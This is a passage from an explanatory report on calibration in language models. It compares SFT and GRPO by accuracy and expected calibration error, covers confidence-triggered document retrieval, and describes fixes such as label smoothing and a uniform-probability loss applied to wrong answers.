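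The repair made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues let each model do so whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions for which the original model looked up documents rose only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the share rose from 2% to 84% over the same thresholds, and looking up documents for 58% of questions brought 95% of the possible improvement.

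Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, also tested calibration on data outside the training set. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples, either from CommonsenseQA or from a set of prompts that the model had to label safe or unsafe. OpenBookQA and XSTest are similar tests that the models hadn't trained on. These are averages over the three models:

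| Test | Accuracy: before / SFT / GRPO | ECE: before / SFT / GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained) | 75.0 / 76.3 / 79.8 | 0.23 / 0.07 / 0.19 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 86.3 / 86.9 / 91.1 | 0.12 / 0.05 / 0.08 |
| OpenAI Moderation (trained) | 79.4 / 86.5 / 88.5 | 0.19 / 0.04 / 0.11 |
| XSTest (new) | 79.8 / 83.0 / 84.6 | 0.19 / 0.09 / 0.15 |

SFT had the lower ECE on all four tests, and GRPO had the higher accuracy. GRPO's improvement in ECE came mostly from its gain in accuracy, since nearly all its answers still had a probability close to 1.

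However, the GRPO models reasoned before answering, while SFT had trained the models to give only a label. Yaldiz and colleagues found that in the original models, between 94.6% and 99.9% of sampled answers had a probability above 0.99 once the reasoning was complete. When they replaced a model's reasoning with text that supported a different answer, the model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time, again with near certainty. The answer's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning supports it rather than how likely it is to be right. SFT on written reasoning might produce the same overconfidence, but neither GRPO comparison tested this on these multiple-choice and labeling tasks.

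In the same experiment, almost none of the sampled answers had moderate confidence, so ordinary RL had almost no examples of appropriate doubt to reinforce and couldn't fix the problem. Yaldiz and colleagues added a loss that pushes the answer token towards equal probabilities for all options whenever the model is wrong. This cut ECE by up to 9 points compared with GRPO and kept accuracy about the same.

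Both GRPO comparisons began with overconfident models, so they don't show RL destroying good calibration that SFT would have preserved. SFT doesn't always help either, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT on general instructions can significantly worsen calibration. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the example, reduced calibration error for every combination of model and training set, with little loss of accuracy.

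The choice of SFT examples also affects calibration. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models' stated confidence was less accurate when the confidence examples came only from correct answers. The best version was trained on confidence for both correct and incorrect answers, but on reasoning only from correct ones.
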